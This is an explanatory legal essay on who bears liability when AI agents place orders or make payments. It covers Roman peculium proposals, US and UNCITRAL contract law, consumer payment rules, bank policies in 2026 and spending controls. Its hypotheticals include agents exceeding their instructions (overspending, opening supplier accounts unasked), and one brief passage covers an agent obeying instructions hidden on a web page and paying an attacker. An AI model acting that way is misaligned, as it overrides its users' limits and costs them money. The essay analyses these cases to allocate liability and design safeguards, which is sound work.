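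Heine and Quintavalla also consider whether lawmakers should introduce full or limited liability first. Most historians think that praetors introduced full liability before limited liability, but Luuk de Ligt argues for the opposite order. Lawmakers who wanted to encourage experiments with AI could follow de Ligt's order, starting with a cap on liability and adding stricter rules later. Those more concerned about counterparties would start with full liability. Heine and Quintavalla admit that the evidence for either history is thin, and even if historians settled the question, a modern legislature would still have to decide whose interests to put first.

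### A fund as a legal requirement

Katz proposed limited liability as a reward for providing a fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that the law could require one. It compares a digital peculium to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until certain conditions are met, and says that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance to cover damage they might cause.

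They describe the Roman limit on the owner's liability but do not say that the modern owner would have the same protection. Without that protection, the fund is only a compulsory deposit, and the shop would still owe the other 4,000 dollars on the wholesaler's invoice.

The table shows how the proposals would apply to that invoice if the shop is solvent, the order binds it, and the agent's fund holds $10,000 with no other claims on it.

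| Proposal | Circumstances | Wholesaler can claim |
|---|---|---:|
| Katz | The shop registered the agent | $10,000 |
| Katz | The shop did not register the agent | $14,000 |
| Izumo, if his rules covered software | The wholesaler could have checked the fund | $10,000 |
| Izumo, if his rules covered software | The wholesaler could not have checked it | $14,000 |
| Heine and Quintavalla | Buying stock was one of the agent's assigned tasks | $14,000 |
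| Heine and Quintavalla | The shop had only given the agent a fund | $10,000 |
| Leibo and colleagues | The law requires a fund but sets no cap | $14,000 |

### The argument for a cap

The proposals that include a cap rely on much the same argument:

1. A principal cannot foresee everything its agent will do.
2. If the principal may owe any amount for acts it did not foresee, it will delegate less than would be useful.
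3. Counterparties will deal with the agent if they can see a fund from which they will be paid.
4. The law should therefore limit the principal's liability to the fund.

Principals cannot foresee everything, but they may still be able to limit the damage. The shop doesn't know which wholesaler its agent will choose, but it can require its approval for any order above $10,000. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, observes that the law treats an algorithm's error as its user's own, just as it holds a writer to a slip of the pen. The wholesaler knows even less about the agent than the shop does, so the agent's unpredictability explains why the shop would like a cap on its liability, but not why the wholesaler should bear the loss.

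How much useful delegation full liability prevents is an empirical question, and the proposals include no estimate. It clearly does not prevent all such delegation, since people already let agents make purchases without a special liability cap. It may also prevent some delegation that would do more harm than good.

Suppose the shop could let its agent speculate with goods bought on credit, with an even chance of gaining 30,000 dollars or losing 40,000. The average result is a loss of 5,000, so a fully liable shop would have good reason to forbid it. If the shop could lose only the 10,000 in the fund, it would gain 10,000 on average, while its suppliers would lose 15,000. Heine and Quintavalla count owners' reduced need to monitor their slaves as an advantage of the peculium. In this example, the suppliers are harmed because the shop has no interest in monitoring its agent.

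Suppliers who knew about the speculation could refuse credit or charge more for it. The argument for a cap is therefore much stronger if suppliers can find out what the fund is worth and rely on it still being there when they need it.

### Emptying the fund and copying the agent

Katz asked in a footnote what stopped a Roman owner from taking back the peculium before judgment, and left the question for further research. The praetor's rule on bad faith helped only creditors who could prove what the owner intended. A modern register could protect creditors better if the financial institution refused to release money already committed to a deal.

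Checking the balance is not enough for a seller who gives credit. Izumo expected automated deals to involve immediate payment, as at a toll gate, but the wholesaler gives the shop thirty days to pay. The fund might hold 14,000 dollars on the day of delivery and nothing when the invoice falls due, perhaps because the agent has honestly paid other sellers in the meantime. The wholesaler therefore needs 14,000 dollars in the fund reserved for it.

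A principal can also copy an AI agent in seconds, and the copies could together promise more than the fund holds. Ten copies sharing a $10,000 fund could each order $8,000 of goods, for a total of $80,000. A register could prevent this by recording each commitment against the fund, whichever copy made it.

A harder problem is a principal who abandons an indebted agent and starts a copy under a new name with a new fund. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a phoenix company, whose owners leave their debts in an old company and carry on the same business in a new one. They suggest non-transferable identities and a probationary period for new agents whose operators have already faced sanctions. Both measures depend on knowing which people are behind the agent, because a new copy has no record of its own.

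Even with a secure fund, a large wholesaler could refuse to supply the shop unless the shop guaranteed every order. The cap would then protect the shop mainly from sellers with less bargaining power. A stranger, such as the florist, could not ask for a guarantee.

### An agent with nothing to lose

A slave who managed a peculium might hope to buy his freedom with it. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) reports that owners in the early Empire freed about a tenth of their slaves every five years, and cites the theory that the prospect of freedom made slaves work harder. Owners could also punish a slave who lost their money.

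Katz doubted that such incentives could apply to the software agents of his time. Heine and Quintavalla similarly think incentives would be useless for AI systems themselves, though the law could still influence the companies that make them.

One possible reply is to give AI systems property. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, but that the threat of losing property could deter one that has some. A digital peculium would not deter an agent in this way, because the money in it belongs to the principal. Even an agent that owned its fund would try to protect it only if its training or instructions led it to.

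The people who choose an AI agent's training and instructions have something to lose, so the law can influence the agent through them. But a cap reduces what the principal can lose. In Rome, the slave's hope of freedom might partly make up for an owner's lack of care, but nothing comparable makes up for a principal's inattention to an AI agent.

### Why not use a company?

The shop can already cap its liability by forming a subsidiary, giving it 10,000 dollars and having the agent buy on the subsidiary's behalf. If the wholesaler contracts with the subsidiary, it can normally reach only the subsidiary's assets. Unlike a peculium, the subsidiary's money is also safe from the shop's landlord.

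Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if they needed to, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and followed existing rules for companies. Under those rules, courts can disregard limited liability when owners use it to commit fraud or injustice.

Katz thought a registered fund would be much simpler than a company. It would have one owner, so it would need no rules on shareholders or corporate governance. It would also need no separate accounts of income and spending, because both would count as the owner's. This would save money, but it could also bring back a problem Roman creditors faced, because without accounts a creditor would struggle to show that the owner had drained the fund, unless the financial institution kept its own record of every withdrawal.

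Simplicity matters most for small sums. Izumo gives the example of a refrigerator that orders groceries from a monthly fund of 30,000 yen, which no household would form a company to manage. But the household hardly needs a new liability rule either, since the supermarket can check the balance before each sale and refuse any order the fund does not cover. Izumo would generally forbid robots to invest their funds, because company law and financial regulation already govern investment.

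Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, a newsletter article, proposes building a modern peculium from existing contract, property, trust, company and financial-services law. The principal would sign a digital mandate setting out the agent's objectives and its permitted assets, counterparties and kinds of transaction. The mandate could restrict the agent, but it would not obviously limit the claim of a seller who had never seen it. The principal would still need a company or the seller's agreement to cap their liability.

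A new law would therefore be most useful for deals too small or too brief to justify forming a company, with counterparties who have agreed to nothing in advance. Katz had this kind of open market in mind. It is unclear whether such deals are common and valuable enough to justify a register and a new form of limited liability.

### A model taken from slavery

Chesterman accepts that a legal system could create something like a peculium, but he thinks "long discarded laws associated with slavery" are a poor argument for doing so. He also warns that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivializing the moral achievement of human rights.

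Scholars who use the comparison generally try to limit it. Deibel calls slavery immoral, past and present, and says she does not want to revive Roman remedies. She is interested in how Roman lawyers could treat someone as a person for some purposes and as a thing for others. Heine and Quintavalla stress that slaves were people who could think and feel, and could do far more than present AI systems can do on their own.

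Chesterman is right that Roman practice does not justify a modern cap. The peculium operated in a society where owners could beat slaves, sell them or promise them freedom, so we could learn little about software even from clear evidence that it had worked. But the argument for a cap does not depend on Rome, because one could make it from the history of companies alone. It would still face the same objections about careless principals and empty funds.

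The Roman cases are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong. A designer who ignored them because of their origin would have to rediscover the same problems.

### A fund without legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as a human or a company. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could have a peculium, which belonged to the slave's owner. The fund also belongs to the owner in Katz's and Izumo's schemes, so an AI agent can have one without becoming a legal person.

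Pagallo argues that the debate often confuses legal personhood with the ability to act for someone else in business. He notes that the European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personhood of its own. Lawmakers could register AI systems, attach capital to them or make their finances transparent without granting them legal personhood. He rejects full personhood for AI systems for the foreseeable future.

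In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Experts objected in an open letter, and Izumo recounts that the Commission left the idea out of its plans for AI in April 2018. He presents the digital peculium as an alternative that avoids the dispute.

Making an AI agent a legal person would do little for claimants if the agent had no fund. Chesterman points out that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, even though it might own nothing. If the car also had a fund, a claimant could collect from the fund, but he would be suing the car, and its owner might not have to appear in court. With a peculium, the owner remains the defendant, even if he owes only a limited sum.

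The case for personhood is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay claims when the shipowner is far away or hidden behind other companies. In their view, maritime law treats the ship as a person for this purpose, and the law could treat an ownerless agent the same way.

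*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reads lawsuits against goods differently, as a way for a court to decide who should have the goods when their owner is absent or unknown. It mentions an 1828 American case, United States v. 422 Casks of Wine, in which the court did not hold the wine responsible for anything. By the same reasoning, a court could use an ownerless agent's fund to pay a claim without making the agent a legal person. The court would need some way to reach the money, which is easy if a bank holds it and much harder if only the agent has the password.

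## Who is bound today when an AI agent contracts or pays

Most AI agents have an owner whom a seller can find. Existing contract law generally makes that owner a party to any contract the agent makes, and liable for the full price. If the shop only restricts what its agent can pay, it would still owe the full 14,000 dollars.

### Contracts that nobody reads

Two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. This rule is in section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission wrote for the American states. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) also covers a program that deals with a person, as the shop's agent does if a clerk at the wholesaler answers its e-mails.

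Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar effect. A court there cannot refuse to enforce a contract merely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the law attributes their actions to the person being sued.

The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 assumes that an electronic agent can act only within its preset programming. But it adds that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" more widely.

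Section 14 removes an objection to the contract but does not determine who is bound by it. Under section 9, an electronic message is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment describes a person's electronic agent as a tool and treats its acts as the person's own. Ordinary contract law governs the rest, so a buyer can still plead fraud or mistake. An explanation published by the Alaska Legislature stresses that the Act is not a general contracting statute, and under Ohio's version of section 14, reproduced by Trellis, the terms of an automated contract depend on the substantive law that applies to it.

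Section 10 of the Act lets a person who mistypes an order to a seller's program undo it if the program gave her no chance to correct the error, she acts promptly, and she has not benefited from the goods. The seller has no matching right when its own program makes an error in dealing with a person, and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Article 7 of the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), sets a more direct rule that does not depend on anyone's will. It addresses a concern, explained in an UNCITRAL working paper, that the output of an autonomous AI system may be difficult to trace to the will of a particular party. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action the system's action is. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that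 purpose, and that person cannot escape this rule merely because the outcome was unexpected.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Model Law in December 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Meanwhile, businesses can adopt similar rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides such terms, drafted with UNCITRAL's collaboration, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved the May draft.

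### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its prices based on the other orders there. If there were too few orders, the program offered to sell ether at a fixed fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price.

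In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped its program from placing orders, leaving almost no orders on the market. Quoine's system then wrongly classified two customers who had traded on credit as unable to cover their debts, and closed their positions by buying ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price for that amount would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

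Quoine argued that B2C2 could not hold the two customers to the price because they had bought by mistake. Under the law of unilateral mistake, this defence depends on what the other side knew. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen a price of 10 bitcoin as a safeguard for an empty market and had not expected anyone to pay it by mistake. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the sale. B2C2 won by four judges to one.

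Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, and the judges confined it to such programs. An AI agent that bargains by e-mail may agree to a price that no programmer ever considered. If the shop's agent offered $140,000 for goods worth $14,000, and the wholesaler's own AI agent accepted, neither developer would have known anything relevant about the deal, but a court could still decide the case under Lord Mance's test.

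Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to his view. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the wholesaler cannot rely on an action that the shop could not reasonably have expected, if the wholesaler knew or should have known that the shop did not expect it. A tenfold price would probably meet this test. An order for three times the usual quantity might not, because shops sometimes have a good reason to stock up. If the wholesaler's software accepts an order within a second and a manager first sees it the next morning, a court would also have to decide whether the manager's later knowledge counts.

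### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page on the same site, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

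In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another.

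This tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also based its decision on negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone relies), not breach of contract. But the case matters to a principal whose agent writes its own messages. If the shop's agent assures the wholesaler that the shop has set aside enough money for the order, the shop may be liable for that statement as well as for the order.

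### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee orders goods from a wholesaler, her principal is liable for the whole price if she has either actual or apparent authority. She has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants her to place the order. She has apparent authority if the wholesaler reasonably believes that she may place the order and that belief comes from something the principal did, such as giving her the title of purchasing manager. The appointment and the notice outside the shop had much the same effect in Rome.

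An agent's own claims do not normally create apparent authority. If a stranger e-mails the wholesaler and says she buys for the shop, the shop owes nothing. The shop's AI agent is in a different position if the shop has set it up to write from the shop's e-mail address and has paid for its earlier orders, because those are the shop's own actions.

The English case of *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893) went further. A brewery bought a pub and kept the former owner, Humble, as manager, with his name still over the door. It forbade him to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit from a seller who thought he still owned the pub. The seller had never heard of the brewery, so he could not have relied on anything it did. The court still made the brewery pay, because buying cigars was a usual part of a pub manager's job. Many lawyers have criticized the decision, but American law has a similar rule. A hidden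 principal cannot rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably expect such an agent to have.

The shop's 10,000-dollar limit is an instruction of this sort. Unless the wholesaler knew about the limit or had reason to ask, it affects only the shop's relationship with its agent or with the company that supplies the agent, no matter how strictly the bank enforces it.

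The shop can change this by telling the wholesaler about the limit. In the United States, a message stating the limit probably counts even if nobody at the wholesaler reads it. Under section 15 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a party receives an electronic message when it reaches the right system in a form that system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. A company that lets software accept its orders would have little basis for objecting that only the software received the warning.

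### Whether software can have authority

Strictly, the authority rules may not apply to AI agents, although they fit them neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American statement of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition, under which the agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Software is not a person, and it is doubtful whether it can agree to anything or owe a duty. A comment in the *Restatement* accordingly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

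Scholars have argued over this for decades, and Kolt lists work on both sides. In 2009, Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed using agency law to solve the problem of contracts made by software. Matthew Oliver argued in 2021 that algorithms are not agents, and preferred the ordinary rules about offers and mistakes.

Kolt thinks agency law helps identify what can go wrong. In his example, a user gives an AI agent 100,000 dollars and tells it to make a million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which websites it may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Courts have long filled such gaps in instructions to people. Kolt is less confident about the usual remedies, because a principal may be unable to monitor an agent that works very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

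For an ordinary order, the shop owes the 14,000 dollars whether the agent is its tool or its representative with apparent authority. The two views lead to different results when the shop has done nothing to suggest that the agent may buy. Suppose the shop uses an agent only to compare prices, but the agent opens an account with a new supplier in the shop's name and orders goods. If the agent is a tool, the order is the shop's own, and the shop can avoid it only by showing a mistake that the supplier should have noticed. Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority, and the supplier would struggle to show that the shop did anything to create apparent authority.

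Agency law would then leave the supplier worse off than if a person had placed the order. A person who claims authority she lacks is normally liable to the supplier for the loss. The supplier cannot sue software, so it would have to find a claim against the company that developed or ran the agent. This is a good reason to prefer the tool view, at least where the shop gave the agent the means to place orders. The shop could have withheld those means, and the supplier had no way to discover what the agent was for.

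Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, fear a wider gap in responsibility. They note that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI systems personhood. They imagine a user who asks an AI system for a market report. The system launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale, and everyone involved can say that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying. This is a serious problem for wrongs that depend on intention or foresight, but it matters much less for contracts, because a buyer owes the agreed price whether or not she was at fault.

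### Shoppers who hand over their cards

The law can treat a sale and the payment for it differently. A shopper may owe a seller for her agent's purchase and still have a claim against her bank, or she may owe the seller nothing and have no claim against the bank. Legislators have given consumers special protection against payments they did not authorize, and the question is whether it covers payments by an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

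Suppose a user gives an AI agent access to her account and asks it to buy running shoes for at most 100 dollars. It buys a pair for 400.

If the agent pays by debit card or bank transfer in the United States, Regulation E applies. It limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers to 50 dollars if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and to larger sums if she is slower. But a transfer is not unauthorized if she gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable for the transfers when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave.

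The rule's use of the word "person" is unlikely to help her, even though an AI agent is not one. Either she made the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool, or the company that runs the agent made it, using access she gave. Either way, she bears the extra 300 dollars unless the seller takes the shoes back.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a pilot who had been given a credit card to buy fuel for a company's jet used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card had made him appear authorized to the fuel sellers. A seller that receives the right card details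 from an AI agent could make the same argument.

One advantage of credit cards is that the cardholder can often raise against the card issuer a complaint she has against the seller, for example that the shoes never arrived. But if the seller delivered the shoes the agent ordered, her complaint is about the agent, and this right does not cover it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

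Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and it cannot prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right credentials. The consumer usually bears at most 50 euros of the loss, but she bears all of it if she was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials.

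If an AI agent buys shoes for 400 euros, its user in Paris could argue that she never consented to the payment. The bank could reply that she had authorized the agent to consent for her, or that giving it her password was grossly negligent. The Directive does not mention AI agents, and the outcome may depend on how the agent got access. A user who approves the agent through a procedure offered by her bank has a much better case than one who types her password into an unknown program.

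The payer can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the seller, not her agent, triggered the payment. Her authorization must not have stated an exact amount, and the charge must be more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule was written for charges such as hotel and car-rental bills, but it fits an agent's open-ended permission to pay rather well.

The shop has less protection than either shopper. Regulation E covers only accounts for personal or household use, and European banks can exclude many of the Directive's rules in contracts with businesses. For transfers between businesses, American law generally lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's if the customer authorized it, is liable for it under agency law, or agreed to a reasonable security procedure that the bank followed in good faith.

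### Banks and regulators in late 2026

In October 2026, large American banks began to shut outside agents out of their customers' accounts. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the biggest were turning away agents that tried to use a customer's login. Citi did not allow agents to log in or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only information through some services. Bank of America restricted them while it worked out who would be liable for payments authorized by AI, and wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase also planned to block them. The banks also had a commercial interest in keeping agents out, which they told regulators could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more.

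Some banks then rewrote their terms for customers who used agents anyway. From 24 November, according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The full agreement goes further than this summary. It deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026) and covers business customers as well as consumers. Colliander notes in *Bankerna* (2026) that several banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

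Citi's new terms make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). A court may not enforce this against consumers, because the statute behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. A term that makes a consumer pay when her agent exceeds its instructions takes few rights from her, because she would probably have had to pay anyway. But if a thief steals her password from the agent's provider and empties her account, she did not give the thief access, and the transfer looks like an ordinary unauthorized one.

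The answer is less clear when an attacker hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them and pays him. The attacker has no password, and the payment comes from an agent to which the customer gave access. A bank could compare this to a swindler persuading a customer to make a payment herself, which Regulation E does not generally treat as unauthorized. The customer could reply that nobody deceived her and that she made no decision.

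Regulators had not settled these questions by early December, but they were looking at whether the banks' liability terms were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York suggested that AI providers should instead bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider is the only one of the three that can change how the agent behaves. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expected the issue to test existing consumer law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

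### Capping liability with a company

The shop can already cap its liability to ordinary trade creditors by placing the agent's 10,000 dollars in a subsidiary, such as a limited liability company. The cap holds only if the shop and its agent treat the company as a separate business.

The simplest way to lose this protection is to use the wrong name. If the agent writes from the shop's e-mail address, signs as the shop's purchasing department and never mentions the company, the wholesaler has good reason to think it is dealing with the shop. The shop is then liable under the rules on apparent authority, and the company does not shield it. A human buyer might remember which company she works for, but an AI agent will use whatever name is in its instructions or in the earlier e-mails it can see, so the owner needs to check what it sends.

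A court can also disregard a company that its owner has not treated as separate. In *Kinney Shoe Corporation v Polan* (1991), Lincoln Polan had formed a company to rent a building. He put no money into the company, which had no officers and held no meetings. Polan paid the first instalment of rent himself, and the company paid nothing after that. A federal appeals court, applying West Virginia law, made Polan personally liable for the company's debt.

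Under West Virginia law, a court may treat a creditor such as a bank, which would normally investigate a company's finances before signing, as having accepted the risk that the company is underfunded. The judges held that they did not have to apply this exception and refused to let Polan benefit from it, even if the landlord could have made the same checks.

Courts seldom disregard a company only because it has too little capital. They usually also look for something else, such as mixed accounts or fraud. An owner who puts in 10,000 dollars for an agent that places orders of a few thousand is fairly safe. The risk is greater if the agent routinely orders 200,000 dollars of goods on credit, or if the owner pays its own rent from the company's account and tops the account up whenever the agent runs short. An agent with access to both the owner's and the company's accounts could mix their funds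 without anyone deciding to do so.

The owner also cannot protect the money by withdrawing it once the company is in trouble. American law lets creditors recover what a company transferred to avoid paying them, as the praetor did for creditors of a peculium. If the company was insolvent and received too little in return, they can recover the transfer without proving intent. Roman creditors had no such remedy when an owner withdrew money and claimed an innocent reason.

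The company's protection of its owner has two further limits, however well the owner keeps the accounts. First, if the shop guarantees the company's debts to a supplier, its liability to that supplier is not capped. Second, the company protects the shop only from the company's liabilities. If the shop's manager carelessly tells the wholesaler that the company has 50,000 dollars, or sets up the agent so badly that it causes harm, she and the shop may be liable for their own negligence.

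A company also costs money to keep. In California, a limited liability company owes at least 800 dollars a year in tax, which is 8 per cent of the agent's fund.

### Capping liability with a contract term

The shop could instead ask each seller to agree to collect only from the agent's account. The shop doesn't need to set up a company for this, and a court will normally enforce such an agreement between businesses unless the shop has acted fraudulently. But the seller has to agree before or when it makes the contract, so a term that first appears in a reply to the invoice is too late.

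If the agent includes the cap in its order and the wholesaler ships the goods without objecting, the wholesaler has probably accepted it. The result is much less certain if the wholesaler sends back a confirmation with its own standard terms, which demand payment in full. American courts apply a notoriously difficult rule to these exchanges, under which conflicting terms may cancel out. Ordinary law, which sets no cap, would then apply. The shop can reduce this risk by stating that it will buy only on its own terms and by refusing goods that arrive on any others.

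An agent that negotiates by e-mail may also give up the cap. A wholesaler that dislikes the term will ask the agent to remove it, perhaps in exchange for a discount, and an agent told to get the lowest price may agree. The wholesaler could reasonably believe that an agent able to propose a term could also drop it. The shop should therefore state in the order that only a named person can change the cap.

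### The 14,000-dollar order under present law

The table applies these rules to the shop's order, assuming that the shop can pay its debts and that no other creditor has a claim on the 10,000 dollars.

| What happened | Wholesaler can probably collect in total |
|---|---:|
| The agent ordered in the shop's name, and the wholesaler did not know about the limit | $14,000 |
| Every message stated the limit, and the shop promptly returned the goods | $0 |
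| Every message stated the limit, but the shop learned of the order and sold the goods | $14,000 |
| The wholesaler agreed to collect only from the agent's account | $10,000 |
| A properly run company with $10,000 bought the goods in its own name | $10,000 |
| The same company bought them, and the shop guaranteed its debts | $14,000 |
| The company was supposed to buy them, but the agent used the shop's name | $14,000 |

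Stating the limit has a different effect from a cap. A wholesaler who knows that the agent may spend only 10,000 dollars cannot hold the shop to an order for 14,000. The shop can return the goods and ask for a refund of any money the agent has paid. If the shop knows what happened and sells the goods anyway, it has approved the purchase and owes the full price. With a contractual cap or a separate company, the sale is valid from the start, but the wholesaler can collect only a limited amount.

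A wholesaler that understands either arrangement will probably ask for 4,000 dollars in advance or send a smaller order, rather than ship 14,000 dollars of goods on credit. The cap therefore also reduces how much the shop can buy on credit.

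## Keeping an agent's money separate and limiting what it can spend

A spending limit rarely reduces what the shop owes once its agent has placed an order, but it can prevent mistaken payments. Payment companies now offer several ways to limit what an agent can spend. Some methods set money aside, while others only restrict access to an ordinary account.

### Prepaid balances and virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number with no plastic card. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains how a business can give each agent its own virtual card and limit how much the agent spends, how often, and with what kinds of seller. For example, an agent that books travel might be allowed to pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants. The business can also issue a card that stops working after one purchase.

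The business can have its own software approve or decline each charge. By default, the software has two seconds to respond, after which the card's standing rules apply. A business that relies on this check needs standing rules that are safe even if its software crashes.

An agent can have its own card without having its own money. Ramp, which provides company cards, notes that an agent's card may draw on a bank account, a credit line or a prepaid balance. The agent has a fund if the shop loads 10,000 dollars onto a prepaid balance, but not if the card draws on a credit line, because that money is borrowed and must be repaid.

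Even a prepaid balance gives the wholesaler little security. The shop can usually withdraw whatever the agent has not spent, much as a Roman owner could take back a peculium. The balance also remains one of the shop's assets, so the landlord can normally claim a share of it if the shop fails.

### Payment tokens for a single seller

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for purchases by agents. It uses payment tokens, which stand in for a card and can currently be used only once. Under the protocol's *Delegate payment* rules, each token names the one seller and checkout session it works for, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Adyen, another payments company, asks for the same details.

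Suppose an agent buys packaging for 80 dollars. The agent's side creates a token for 80 dollars and sends it to the seller, who uses it to charge the buyer's ordinary card. The seller never sees the card number and cannot charge 800 dollars by mistake. A thief who copies the token cannot spend it at another shop.

These conditions restrict the seller more than the agent. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the purchase total. An agent that wrongly decides to spend 800 dollars can therefore create one token for 800 dollars, or ten tokens for 80 dollars each, unless something else stops it.

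The token contains no money either. It refers to a card, which may be a credit card, and the agent can revoke the token until the seller uses it. A wholesaler that ships goods before charging the token is giving credit, just as if it had sent an invoice.

Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens that an agent can use with many sellers. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe executive who describes these tokens as limited to what the customer intended. The agent doesn't need a new token for each seller, but a limit on total spending becomes more important.

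### Blockchain accounts and session keys

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone who has the private key to an ordinary blockchain account, which is a secret number, can spend everything in the account. If the shop gives its agent that key, the balance is the only limit on what the agent can spend.

On Ethereum and similar networks, an account can instead be a program with its own rules. The shop keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which works only within set limits. For example, the session key might let the agent pay three named suppliers up to 500 dollars a day until Friday. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a similar tool called Spend Permissions, which lets the owner choose who may spend, in which currency, how much in each period, and when the permission starts and ends.

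The network rejects any payment that breaks these rules, even if someone has tricked the agent into attempting it. But flaws in the code can make the rules fail, and a thief who steals the main key can ignore them. The money still belongs to the shop, so the shop's creditors can claim it if the shop fails. They may struggle to collect it if nobody will give up the key.

### Paying for web requests with x402

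Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 to let software pay for data and services on the web. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for payments but that websites had hardly used.

An agent asks a website for, say, a supplier's credit rating. The site replies with the 402 code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. The site checks the payment, often through an outside service called a facilitator, and sends the rating. In the usual version, the signature covers the exact amount, the recipient and the short period in which the payment is valid, so the facilitator cannot redirect the money or take more.

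Most of these payments use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary currency, usually dollars. The agent cannot spend more than its account holds. It also cannot reverse a payment, as a cardholder sometimes can, so it depends on the seller for a refund.

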